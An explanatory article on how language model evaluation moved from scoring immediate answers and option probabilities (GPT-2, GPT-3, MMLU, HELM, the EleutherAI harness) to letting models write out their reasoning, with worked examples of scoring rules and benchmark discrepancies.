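# How language model evaluation moved from immediate answers to reasoning

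## Two ways to ask a language model a question

A language model is a program that predicts text; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. Researchers evaluate what a language model can do by giving it questions or tasks and scoring the output. Most evaluation relies on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with agreed answers and a rule for marking them, so that researchers can compare many models on the same test. The usual score is accuracy, the share of questions a model gets right. If each question has four options, random guessing gives an accuracy of about 25%.

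An evaluator can ask a language model to answer immediately or let it write out its reasoning first. In 2019, when *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* introduced OpenAI's GPT-2, evaluators scored a model's immediate answer or the probabilities it gave to the options. By late 2026, most leading models wrote long reasoning before answering. Testers such as Artificial Analysis, which describes its methods in *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, let models write as much as their developers permitted and then marked the final answer.

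### Tokens, probabilities and temperature

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. According to Anthropic's *Glossary*, a token is roughly 3.5 English characters for Claude models. Every model has a fixed list of tokens, called its vocabulary. Given some text, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of France is", a good model assigns most of the probability to "Paris" and divides the rest among thousands of other tokens.

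Engineers call one such computation a forward pass. It yields probabilities for a single position and nothing more, so producing a sentence takes a loop: software picks a token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, define the loop exactly. Write TF(x₁, …, xₙ) for the most probable token after the tokens x₁ to xₙ. Then

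xₙ₊₁ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ)

xₙ₊₂ = TF(x₁, …, xₙ, xₙ₊₁)

and so on. Each new token joins the input for the one after it.

Always taking the most probable token is greedy decoding. The alternative is sampling, in which the software draws the next token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Inside the model each token i first receives a raw score yᵢ, and the formula in Mistral AI's *Temperature* turns these scores into probabilities:

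pᵢ = exp(yᵢ / T) / Σₖ exp(yₖ / T)

Here T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. If the vocabulary had only two tokens, with scores 2 and 1, their probabilities at T = 1 would be about 73% and 27%. Halving the temperature would widen the gap to 88% and 12%, and doubling it would narrow the gap to 62% and 38%. The formula is undefined at T = 0, so software treats that setting as an instruction to decode greedily. In an example from Mistral AI, a model is asked to name the best mythical creature in one word. At temperature 0 it always answers "Dragon", but at 0.2 it can also produce the token "Un", presumably the start of "Unicorn".

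A sampled answer can therefore be right on one run and wrong on the next. Setting the temperature to 0 removes most of this variation, but Anthropic warns that identical inputs can still produce different outputs through its service.

### Base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models

Developers first train a model only to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues any text it is given, including a question. The most likely continuation of an exam question might well be another exam question rather than an answer.

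Evaluators worked around this through the prompt, the text they feed to the model. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced OpenAI's GPT-3, established the terms for different kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt describes the task without worked examples. A one-shot prompt adds one example, and a few-shot prompt adds several, typically 10 to 100 in the paper's tests, as many as fit within the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could take in. The examples set up a pattern of question and answer without retraining the model, so the most likely continuation is an answer to the last question. Later evaluations settled on fewer examples. The researcher Nathan Lambert, in *The Evolution of Frontier Model Evaluation*, cites as standard five examples for MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and eight for GSM8K, a set of grade-school math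 word problems.

Developers make an instruction-tuned model by training a base model further on requests paired with good responses, and often on people's rankings of competing responses. The resulting model answers questions without needing examples in the prompt, so the examples became mostly unnecessary. Lambert reports that zero-shot prompting, which leaves them out, was the norm for these models by early 2025.

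A reasoning model has had another round of training, mostly by reinforcement learning, a method that strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the example of asking a model for the sum of all primes below 20. The model writes out a solution, a short program extracts the final number from the text, and the reward is 1 if that number is 77 and 0 otherwise. Repeating this over many questions and attempts makes the model more likely to write the kinds of text that end in correct answers. Models trained this way write a long chain of thought, sometimes thousands of tokens, before they answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 were the first successes.

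*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of models built at the Allen Institute for AI and partner universities. Starting from Olmo 3 Base, the team trained Olmo 3 Instruct to give short replies without writing out any reasoning first, and Olmo 3 Think to write a reasoning trace and then a final answer. Some newer models don't let users choose between the two. According to the 2026 article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reasons on every request, and users can only set how much it reasons, on a five-level scale.

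### One problem, two answers

*Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) established that prompting for written steps can raise benchmark scores. It contains the best-known illustration of how reasoning affects an answer, a word problem about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 of them for lunch and buys 6 more. The problem asks how many apples the cafeteria has now, and the correct answer is 9.

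The paper gives a model this question in two prompts. Both begin with the same worked example, in which Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. In the direct prompt, the example's solution only states that the answer is 11. The model follows this pattern and answers 27 to the cafeteria question.

In the other prompt, the example's solution shows the work: 2 cans of 3 balls make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model continues this pattern too, writing that 23 − 20 = 3, then that 3 + 6 = 9, and answers 9. The two prompts differ only in how the example about Roger reaches its answer. Wei and colleagues call the intermediate steps a chain of thought.

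With an instruction-tuned model, the evaluator can leave out the Roger example and ask for either the number alone or an explanation followed by the number. The reply with an explanation is a little harder to grade because it contains 23, 20, 3, 6 and 9, and a grading program has to work out which of them is the answer. This step is called answer extraction. In this example, the answer follows the fixed phrase "The answer is".

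### Reading probabilities without generating text

An evaluator can also get a direct answer without having the model write anything. This requires a set of options, so suppose the cafeteria question offers four:

A. 9

B. 27

C. 29

D. 49

In log-likelihood scoring, the evaluator gives the model the question and the options, ends the prompt with "Answer:", and runs a single forward pass. This produces a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the evaluator compares the probabilities of "A", "B", "C" and "D". Suppose these are 20%, 35%, 15% and 5%, with the remaining 25% spread over other tokens. "B" has the highest probability, so the evaluator records option B, 27, as the model's answer and marks it wrong. The method is named after the logarithms that evaluators use when they multiply small probabilities.

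The other approach is to let the model generate its reply and compare the text with the correct letter. The two approaches can score the same model differently on the same question. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, gives an example in *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* The correct letter has the highest probability of the four, so the model earns the point under log-likelihood scoring. But the most probable token in the whole vocabulary is "Zygote", so the model would have scored nothing if it had generated its reply. Comparing only the four letters helps the model somewhat, because it rules out every other reply.

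How much this matters varies. Hugging Face ran several models on MMLU with five worked examples in each prompt, which makes stray replies like "Zygote" less likely. The largest version of Meta's LLaMA scored 63.7% when it had to generate the letter and 63.6% when the evaluators compared the probabilities of the four letters. Its score fell to 48.8% when they instead compared the probabilities of the full answers, letter and wording together.

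Log-likelihood scoring requires no random sampling or answer extraction, and it works on a base model that cannot keep to an answer format. However, it requires access to the model's probabilities, which companies selling closed models do not always provide. The answer also has to come from the single forward pass after "Answer:", so the model cannot first write out a step such as 23 − 20 = 3. When a model generates text instead, it can answer immediately or write out steps first.

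### Why writing steps can help

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that passes text through a stack of layers. Developers fix the number of layers when they design the model, so a hard question gets no more layers than an easy one. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers. Each layer can do many calculations in parallel across the whole text, but a calculation in which each step needs the result of the previous one has to fit within the depth of the stack.

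Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) suggested in *Show Your Work* that this was probably part of why models that could write programs did badly at long addition. They had the model write intermediate results in what they called a scratchpad before giving the final answer. Each extra token brings another forward pass, so the amount of computation can grow with the problem. The written results also stay in the text, where later passes can use them. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, describe each intermediate token as "a kind of recurrent state".

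In the cafeteria problem, for example, the direct prompt requires the model to do both the subtraction and the addition in the pass that produces the number after "The answer is". Under the other prompt, an earlier pass produces the 3. The 3 is then part of the input, and the model only has to add 6 to it.

Theorists have made the argument precise. Li and colleagues show that a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence, and that writing T steps raises this number to T. A transformer of fixed depth and fixed numerical precision that writes T steps can compute anything a logic circuit with T gates can. The same kind of transformer gains essentially nothing if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys the wider set of results. Without written steps, transformers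 with realistic precision can solve only problems in a class that constant-depth circuits can solve. With a number of steps polynomial in the input's length, an idealized transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Most complexity theorists believe the second class is much larger, but as of August 2026 no one had proved it.

These theorems describe what a transformer could compute with suitable weights, but training may never find those weights. Kolaitis and Sengupta call linking the theory to real trained models a central challenge. Experimental results are nonetheless consistent with the theorems. Nye and colleagues trained models to add numbers of up to eight digits, then tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models trained without a scratchpad failed completely, while among those trained with one, larger models did steadily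 better. On evaluating polynomials, a much larger model with a few examples in its prompt improved from 8.8% correct to a still poor 20.1% when it wrote out each term first.

When Wei and colleagues had models print a row of dots before answering, accuracy stayed about the same as with direct answers, so the extra tokens apparently have to contain something useful. Not every question needs a long calculation. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) reports that written reasoning raised the accuracy of one small instruction-tuned model, Qwen-2.5-7B, from 23.1% to 91.1% on GSM8K, where problems take several steps of arithmetic, but only from 74.1% to 78.7% on MMLU, where many questions ask for a fact.

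## 2019 to 2022: models are scored on their immediate answers

Before 2019, researchers who wanted a program to answer questions usually trained it on thousands of questions of the same kind, with correct answers, and tested it on questions they had held back. This training also taught the program what an answer should look like. A base model is trained only to continue text, so evaluators needed another way to get answers from it. From 2019 to 2022, they mostly took the first words the model generated or compared the probabilities it gave to a set of options.

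### GPT-2 takes tests without training for them

OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 8 million web documents that Reddit users had linked to. The largest version has 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* argues that a model that predicts such text well enough will also learn to do tasks, because web pages contain examples of people doing them. One page in the training data, for example, quotes a French sentence and then translates it into English. To test the idea, the researchers wrote each task as a text for the model to continue, without training it further.

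Evaluations began by measuring how well a model predicts text. The usual measure is perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability that a model assigns to each word of a text. A model with a perplexity of 20 is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight datasets for testing language models without training on any of them.

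CoQA, a set of conversations about short documents, tested reading comprehension. The prompt held the document, the conversation so far and the characters "A:", and GPT-2 continued the text by greedy decoding. It scored 55 on F1, a measure from 0 to 100 that gives partial credit for words shared with the reference answer. People score about 89. GPT-2 matched or beat three of the four older systems used for comparison, even though those had trained on more than 127,000 of the dataset's questions. But it often answered "who" questions by just giving a name from the document.

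Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, was much harder because the prompt contained no document with the answers. The prompt began with example questions and answers so that the model would continue with a short answer, a format the GPT-3 paper later called few-shot. GPT-2 answered 4.1% of the questions exactly right. Its smallest version did no better than the 1.0% scored by a program that always gave the most common answer to each type of question. Systems that could search for documents scored 30 to 50%. Alec Radford, the first author, tried 100 of the questions himself and got 14 right, or 17 by a more generous count.

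GPT-2's probabilities helped indicate which of its answers were correct, even though its answers were poor overall. Its accuracy was 63.1% on the 1% of questions whose answers it gave the highest probabilities. It gave 83.4% to Charles Darwin as the author of *On the Origin of Species*, but also, incorrectly, 59.2% to California as the largest US state by land area.

The researchers used different cues for other tasks. To get a summary, they added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", after a news article and sampled 100 tokens. The summaries barely beat three sentences picked at random from the article, but they were clearly worse without the cue. To get a translation, the researchers listed example sentences, each joined to its translation by an equals sign, and left the last translation blank.

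When a test offered options, the researchers compared their probabilities. The Children's Book Test removes a word from a story and gives ten candidates. The researchers computed the probability of each candidate together with the rest of the sentence, and chose the candidate with the highest. GPT-2 got 93.3% of common nouns right. They scored the Winograd Schema Challenge, which has 273 puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, in a similar way, and GPT-2 got 70.7%. Brown and colleagues later gave GPT-3 the same test and illustrated the technique with a puzzle in which Grace trades her sweater for a jacket because she thinks one of them "looks dowdy on her". The evaluator writes the sentence once with "sweater" and once with "jacket", and checks in which version the model assigns that ending a higher probability.

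The form of a question could easily hide what a model was able to do. In the LAMBADA test, for example, a model has to predict the last word of a passage. GPT-2 scored 52.7%, and most of its errors were sensible next words that did not end the sentence, since nothing in the prompt indicated that the sentence was about to end. When the researchers blocked common words of that kind, the score rose to 63.2%. A year later, Brown and colleagues rewrote the task as filling in a blank and put solved examples in the prompt. GPT-3 scored 86.4% this way, compared with 76.2% with no examples.

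### GPT-3 picks the likeliest option

GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2. Brown and colleagues needed a fixed procedure to test it on dozens of datasets, and much of the later work followed theirs.

In "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020), each prompt to GPT-3 contained K worked examples, drawn at random from the dataset's training questions and separated by one or two line breaks, followed by the unanswered test question. More examples usually helped, but not always, so where a dataset had a separate set of development questions, the researchers tried several values of K on it and used the best one in the real test.

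ARC, a collection of school science questions, includes a multiple-choice question about which skin surface will produce the most heat when George rubs his hands together: dry palms, wet palms, palms covered with oil or palms covered with lotion. GPT-3's prompt contained the question and the word "Answer:", but not the options. The software added each option to the prompt in turn and computed the probability the model assigned to it, so the four options never appeared together in the model's input.

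Suppose an option a consists of m tokens, t₁ to tₘ, and call everything before it q. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

P(a | q) = P(t₁ | q) × P(t₂ | q, t₁) × … × P(tₘ | q, t₁, …, tₘ₋₁)

Every factor is at most 1, so each further token can only lower the product, and comparing these numbers directly favors short options. On most datasets the team corrected for this by comparing the likelihood per token. In logarithms, that is the average over the option's tokens:

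score(a) = (1/m) × log P(a | q)

This ranks the options in the same order as the m-th root of P(a | q), a kind of average probability per token.

On three datasets, ARC, OpenBookQA and RACE, a different correction gave better results on the development questions. It divides the option's probability by the probability the same words would have after a bare "Answer:" with no question:

score(a) = P(a | q) / P(a | "Answer:")

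The ratio measures how much more probable the question makes the option. Words that are common everywhere have a high denominator, so being common doesn't raise their score.

The two rules can disagree. The following numbers are invented, for the question about George.

| Option | Probability after the question | Per-token likelihood | Probability after a bare "Answer:" | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
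| dry palms | 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.00001 | 1,000 |
| wet palms | 0.04 × 0.5 = 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.0001 | 200 |
| palms covered with oil | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.0054 | 0.27 | 0.00002 | 270 |
| palms covered with lotion | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.0036 | 0.24 | 0.00002 | 180 |

The uncorrected probability is highest for "wet palms". The per-token average is highest for "palms covered with oil", partly because the token "with" is almost certain after "palms covered" and so raises the average, though it has nothing to do with heat. The ratio is highest for "dry palms", which is correct. The model and its probabilities are the same in all three cases, and only the arithmetic differs.

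EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group that trains and tests open models, compared these rules and found that the per-token rule can give different scores to two models that assign exactly the same probability to every possible text. This happens because developers divide text into tokens differently. Dividing by the option's length in bytes, the units in which computers store text, avoids the problem. The ratio takes more computation because it requires an extra run of the model for each option. EleutherAI notes that GPT-3's developers gave no reason for using the ratio on only those three datasets, except that it improved performance.

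For yes-or-no tasks, Brown and colleagues gave the options meaningful names, such as "True" and "False" instead of 1 and 0, and treated the task as multiple choice. For questions without options, GPT-3 generated the answer using beam search, a method related to greedy decoding that keeps several of the most probable partial answers, here four, and extends them in parallel.

TriviaQA, a set of quiz questions, lists variant wordings of its answers. For the painter of *Nude Descending a Staircase*, the accepted answers include "Marcel Duchamp", "Henri-Robert-Marcel Duchamp" and "r mutt", a pseudonym Duchamp used. GPT-3 got 64.3% right with no examples in the prompt, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The best earlier model that answered from memory scored 60.5%, after training on question answering. On Natural Questions, GPT-3 scored 29.9% with examples, compared with 4.1% for GPT-2. Immediate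 answers from a large enough model therefore worked rather well for recalling facts.

"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" (2020) tested GPT-3 on ten types of arithmetic problem, with 2,000 problems of each type. The model had to give the exact answer to questions such as "What is 48 plus 76?" immediately after "A:". With examples in the prompt, it got every two-digit addition right and 80.2% of three-digit additions. Accuracy fell to about 25% with four digits and 9 to 10% with five. The wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which suggests that the model was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a memorized sum. It solved only 21.3% of expressions with three single-digit numbers, such as 6 + (4 × 8). Each operation is easy alone, but the second needs the result of the first, which the model could not write down before answering.

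### MMLU reduces the answer to a letter

By 2020 the standard tests were becoming too easy for language models. The best systems passed human scores on GLUE, a set of language tasks from 2018, within about a year, and models made similarly fast progress on its harder successor, SuperGLUE. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced MMLU, a test of what models had learned from their training text. It has 15,908 questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students collected the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam.

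Some researchers at the time wanted to judge models on the text they write. Hendrycks and colleagues considered this but chose multiple-choice questions with four options, because generated text is hard to grade and there was no standard way to measure it.

The prompt starts with a line introducing multiple-choice questions about the subject. Five solved questions follow, the same five for every test question in that subject, and then the test question with its options and the word "Answer:". The evaluator then scores the letters "A", "B", "C" and "D" by log-likelihood.

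The model has all four options in its input, unlike in GPT-3's version of ARC. Each candidate is a single token, so the scores need no correction for length. But the model has to connect each letter with the option next to it, a separate skill that some models turned out to lack.

Some questions require more than recalling a fact. In one example from the paper, 4 daps equal 7 yaps and 5 yaps equal 3 baps (the units are made up), and the problem is to find how many daps equal 42 baps. A student would convert 42 baps to 70 yaps, then 70 yaps to 40 daps. The model must give the letter next to "40" immediately, without writing out these steps. GPT-3 got this question right, but its accuracy on high school mathematics was low.

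GPT-3 scored 43.9% overall, against 25% for guessing. The three smaller versions tested, with up to 13 billion parameters, did no better than chance. Without the five examples, the largest version dropped to about 37.7%. Online workers with no special training scored 34.5%, and the team estimated that experts in each subject would reach about 89.8%. UnifiedQA, a model with 11 billion parameters, beat GPT-3 with 48.9% because its developers had trained it further on other question-answering datasets. The team also scored UnifiedQA differently, by having it generate an answer and then finding the option that shared the most tokens with that answer.

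GPT-3's scores ranged from 69% on US foreign policy to 26% on college chemistry. Nine of its ten weakest subjects were scientific or mathematical and involved calculation. Hendrycks and colleagues suspected that the model picked up facts more readily than procedures. GPT-3 could spell out PEMDAS, the school mnemonic for the order of operations, but it completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3.

That explanation may be right, but the test could not rule out another one. A model that knew the procedure and needed three lines to carry it out would have got the same low score. Besides struggling with calculation, GPT-3 did badly on professional law and on a set of questions about moral scenarios.

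### Shared software makes the method routine

Each group that tested a model in these years had to write the prompts and scoring code for every benchmark, or copy somebody else's from an incomplete description. By 2021 EleutherAI had released a shared program, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, which runs many benchmarks on any model. *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models* (Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works and what its developers learned from running it.

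A benchmark in the harness is essentially a short configuration file that names the dataset, gives a prompt template, lists the candidate answers and sets the scoring rule. A user can switch ARC from comparing the wording of the options to comparing their letters by editing a few lines. The harness can measure a model in three ways: by the log-likelihood it assigns to a given answer, by its perplexity on a text, or by the text it generates up to a stopping point.

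The log-likelihood takes less computation than the formula suggests. A single forward pass produces a prediction at every position in the text, although generation uses only the last one. The harness therefore joins the question and an option into one text, runs the model once, and reads off the probability of each of the option's tokens. Four options take at most four passes, or just one if the options are single letters.

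The harness reports two accuracies for a multiple-choice test, one from the raw log-likelihoods and one from the log-likelihoods divided by each answer's length in bytes. Biderman and colleagues defend this kind of scoring for small models and base models, but concede that generated answers are closer to how people use chatbots.

Researchers at Stanford University wanted comparable results as well as shared code. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) introduced HELM, which tested 30 models from 12 organizations under the same conditions. Its 16 core scenarios include answering questions and summarizing news. It measures accuracy and six other properties, including bias, toxicity and whether a model's probabilities match how often it is right. Before HELM, models had been tested on an average of 17.9% of the core scenarios, and some prominent models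 had no tests in common. HELM raised the average to 96.0%. The evaluation took 17.4 million queries, about 19,500 hours of graphics processor time, and $38,001 for access to commercial models.

HELM standardized the details that earlier researchers had chosen by preference. Every model got up to five examples, the same ones for each question in a scenario, and the team ran everything three times with different examples to see how much the choice affected the results. For questions in the MMLU format, the team set the temperature to 0 and limited the output to one token, so no model could write out its reasoning. Liang and colleagues knew of chain-of-thought prompting, which was new that year, and expected that it could raise scores, but they left it to future work because they wanted simple prompts that would treat all models alike.

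The team found it difficult to treat models alike. For six of the models, they compared three ways of asking multiple-choice questions: showing all the options together and asking for a letter, scoring each option separately by its probability, and doing the same with a correction like GPT-3's ratio. The results for two of the models on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science, were as follows.

| Model | Options together | Separate | Separate, corrected |
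|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-175B (Meta) | 30.9% | 44.6% | 58.6% |
| Anthropic-LM v4-s3 (52B) | 69.6% | 44.4% | 55.8% |

The two models are nearly equal when the answer options are scored separately, but Anthropic's is almost 40 points ahead when the options are presented together. On this test and two others, including MMLU, it was the only one of the six models that did best with the options together. On HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the best ending for a passage, all six did best when the evaluators scored each ending separately, as one would expect for a task that amounts to continuing a text. Using the same procedure for every model therefore makes the numbers comparable but may not give each model a fair chance. Liang and colleagues left open how to compare models in such a case.

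### One benchmark, three scores

The problem became public in 2023, when users of Hugging Face's leaderboard of open models noticed that Meta's LLaMA scored far lower on MMLU there than in Meta's own paper. The leaderboard used the EleutherAI harness, while Meta had adapted the code that came with the benchmark. Hugging Face then ran a set of models through the benchmark's original code, HELM and the harness.

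| Model | HELM | Original code | Harness (January 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B | 63.7% | 63.6% | 48.8% |
| LLaMA-30B | 58.3% | 58.4% | 45.7% |
| Falcon-40B | 57.1% | 55.8% | 52.7% |
| GPT-NeoX-20B | 25.6% | 26.2% | 33.3% |
| Falcon-7B | 27.8% | 25.4% | 35.0% |

LLaMA-65B leads Falcon-40B, a model from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute, by about 7 points in the first two columns and trails it by about 4 in the third. The smaller LLaMA-30B is slightly ahead of Falcon-40B in the first two columns and 7 points behind in the third.

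The prompts differed a little. For example, the harness left out the line naming the subject and put the word "Choices:" before the options. The programs differed more in what they compared. The original code picks the most probable of the four letters, while HELM requires the model to generate the letter. With five examples in the prompt, the models rarely generate anything other than one of the four letters, so the first two columns nearly match.

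According to Hugging Face, the harness compared the probabilities of whole answers, each consisting of the letter followed by the wording of the option. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that after "Answer:" a model gives "A" a probability of 50% and "B" 30%. The original code records A. Suppose also that, once the letter is there, the wording of option A has a probability of 20%, because it contains unusual words, and the wording of option B has 60%. The whole answers then have probabilities of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for A and 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 for B, so the harness records B only because A's wording is harder to predict. Dividing by the number of tokens does not fix this, because the letter then counts for only a small part of the average.

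Biderman and colleagues, who develop the harness, describe its older versions slightly differently. They say these versions scored the wording of each option without its letter, so the probabilities the model gave the letters did not affect the score. On either account, the result depends on how predictable the phrasing is as well as on which answer the model favors.

This explains why the columns differ and why the weakest models gained while the strongest lost. GPT-NeoX-20B and Falcon-7B score close to the 25% expected from guessing when choosing a letter. They apparently could not link letters to options, but they still assigned the highest probability to the wording of the right answer somewhat more often than chance would predict. LLaMA-65B could link letters to options, but this ability counted for little in the harness's score. It is less clear why LLaMA-65B lost 15 points and Falcon-40B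 only 3. Falcon's developers had used the full-wording method when they released their models, but nobody has shown that this explains Falcon-40B's smaller loss.

Because the prompts varied too, Hugging Face's comparison does not quite isolate the effect of the scoring method. Biderman and colleagues later gave models identical MMLU prompts, without examples, and scored them once by letter and once by the wording of the options. Mistral-7B got 58.6% by letter and 48.3% by wording, while GPT-NeoX-20B got 24.5% and 27.6%. The pattern is the same, with the strong model scoring about 10 points lower by wording and the weak one about 3 points higher.

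Hugging Face warned that someone who had reproduced LLaMA-65B perfectly could have compared their 48.8% on the leaderboard with the published 63.7% and concluded that the training had gone wrong. The harness's contributors changed its MMLU code to match the original, and Hugging Face began rerunning all the models.

Biderman and colleagues describe a similar near miss with GPT-NeoX-20B, which EleutherAI had trained on its own dataset, the Pile. On the easier half of ARC, the model scores 72.4% when evaluators compare the probabilities it gives to the text of each answer, as GPT-3's developers did, and 26.5% when it has to pick a letter. Biderman and colleagues write that if the letter format had been the standard in 2020, they could very plausibly have dismissed their dataset as worthless and wasted many hours of work and computing on the wrong problem.

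## Why early tests did not let models reason

Evaluators could have let GPT-3 write out its steps before answering, since the software that generates a short answer can also generate a page of working. They rarely did, and the papers that introduced the early tests give some of the reasons. People inferred other reasons later, when they already knew how much written steps can help.

### Testing knowledge and grading it easily

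Hendrycks and colleagues said they designed MMLU to measure knowledge from pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. Immediate answers suit that purpose fairly well, because a model that has absorbed a fact doesn't need to reason to pick it out of four options.

The stated purpose explains only part of the choice. It mainly justified testing models without first training them on similar questions, but a model without that training can still write out steps. Hendrycks and colleagues also wanted to test problem solving, and they noted that college mathematics questions often require chains of reasoning. GPT-3 scored 47.4% on college medicine, 35.0% on college mathematics and 29.9% on elementary mathematics, where guessing gives 25%. They took this as a sign that GPT-3 learns subjects in an unusual order. But MMLU's elementary mathematics includes word problems, and GPT-3 had to do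 every operation before producing its first and only token. The five-point gap between the two mathematics scores could be chance, since some subjects have only 100 questions, but the gap between elementary mathematics and college medicine is probably too large to be chance.

Another stated aim was to test models more as people are tested, but people taking a multiple-choice exam are allowed to think before they answer. Reynolds and McDonell (2021) were early to make this objection, in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They wrote that a person rephrases the question, rules out options and calculates on scratch paper, while a model that must give its verdict in the first token can't do anything similar. They suspected this was part of why GPT-3 barely beat guessing in some MMLU subjects, but they did not rerun the test to check.

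The MMLU paper's other reason, that generated text is hard to grade, explains why its questions have four options but not why models couldn't reason first, since a model can write out steps and then pick a letter. The remaining difficulty is finding that letter in the text. Reynolds and McDonell, who wanted models to reason, pointed out that software can't tell in advance where the reasoning will end, and that the model may state its answer in an unexpected form or never state one. Their workaround was to compute, after every token, the probability that the next words would be "Thus, the correct answer is". The software inserted those words where the probability peaked, and the model completed the sentence.

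Strict grading could easily hide a real improvement. Nye and colleagues gave a large model three worked examples and had it trace short Python programs line by line. The model was supposed to record the final result under the name "output", but it kept using "v0", the name inside the program. Its accuracy was roughly zero under strict grading and 26.5% when the researchers accepted the value of v0 instead, compared with 11% when the model had to give the result immediately.

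There was a simpler solution for mathematics. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from high school competitions. Five of the seven MMLU authors worked on it. Every problem comes with a written solution that uses a typesetting command to put the final answer in a box. A program reads the boxed answer, ignoring spaces and treating 0.5 and 1/2 as the same number. A model that has learned from these solutions can therefore write an answer of any length and still be graded automatically.

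### GPT-2 does worse when it writes a solution first

With grading settled, the MATH team tested whether written steps helped. They first trained GPT-2 on about 5 million generated exercises and more than 100,000 problems from Khan Academy, a free teaching website. Then they trained it on 7,500 MATH problems in an equal mix of two formats. One format followed the problem with "Final Answer:" and the bare answer, and the other with "Full Solution:" and the complete solution. The same model could then give either a bare answer or a full solution, depending on the cue.

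On the 5,000 test problems, the largest GPT-2, with 1.5 billion parameters, got 6.9% right when it answered immediately and 5.3% when it wrote a solution first. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because the search for the most probable text kept 20 candidates for bare answers and 10 for full solutions. Nothing suggests that this difference explains the drop.

Hendrycks and colleagues offered a hypothesis they called snowballing, in which a mistake early in the model's solution becomes part of the input for everything that follows and leads later steps further astray. An immediate answer has no earlier steps that could be wrong. This is the clearest case in which researchers of the time tried written reasoning and their measurements gave them a reason not to use it.

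Other results from the same experiments show how weak the models were. A GPT-2 with 0.7 billion parameters was given the correct solution to each problem up to the final answer, and it completed the answer correctly about 40% of the time. The 1.5-billion-parameter model was asked to find the smallest value of (a² + b²)/(a − b) when ab = 8. It wrote several lines of invalid algebra and then boxed the correct answer, 8.

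Training on the written solutions still helped. The model's immediate answers were right 6.9% of the time with that training, and 6.3% when it was trained only on problems and final answers. Hendrycks and colleagues also expected that writing out solutions might raise accuracy once models' own text no longer interfered with their answers.

"Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset" did not test written steps on its largest model, the version of GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters. That model's prompt included eight solved problems, but only with their final answers, "due to space", and its output was limited to 20 tokens. It scored 5.2%. Space was a real constraint, since eight solutions of 150 tokens each would have used 1,200 of GPT-3's 2,048 tokens before the test problem was added. The paper's evidence against written steps therefore came from a model less than a hundredth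 the size of its largest.

### Bare examples and the cost of longer answers

Base models continue the pattern in their prompt. The solved questions in the MMLU prompt end with a bare letter, so the most likely continuation is another letter. Even if a model had been more likely to start an explanation, log-likelihood scoring would not have recorded it.

Gwern Branwen, a writer who followed GPT-3 closely, speculates in *NN Inner Monologue* that the training text also helps explain why evaluators seldom saw a model reason without being prompted to. People rarely publish their working, so a model that imitates published text will tend to answer immediately unless the prompt steers it elsewhere. This explanation came later, and nobody gave it as a reason for choosing the format.

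The idea that early tests left out reasoning to save computation is also mostly a later inference. MMLU has 14,079 test questions, and scoring the answer letters takes one forward pass per question. If the model writes 300 tokens for each question, the total rises to about 4.2 million passes. The computation grows by much less than the number of passes, because the first pass processes the whole prompt, while each later pass processes only one new token if the software stores its earlier results. With a 600-token prompt, 300 tokens of reasoning raise the number of tokens processed per question from 600 to 900. The waiting time grows far more, because the 300 passes have to run one after another.

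A large company could afford to have models write out their reasoning. In 2021, OpenAI had models write 100 solutions to each of 7,500 training problems for another project, or 750,000 in total. The expense presumably mattered more to a university group that paid for access to somebody else's model.

Length limits were harder to get around. The model that Nye and colleagues used for Python programs could generate at most 512 tokens, so they kept only the 212 of 500 test problems whose written steps would fit.

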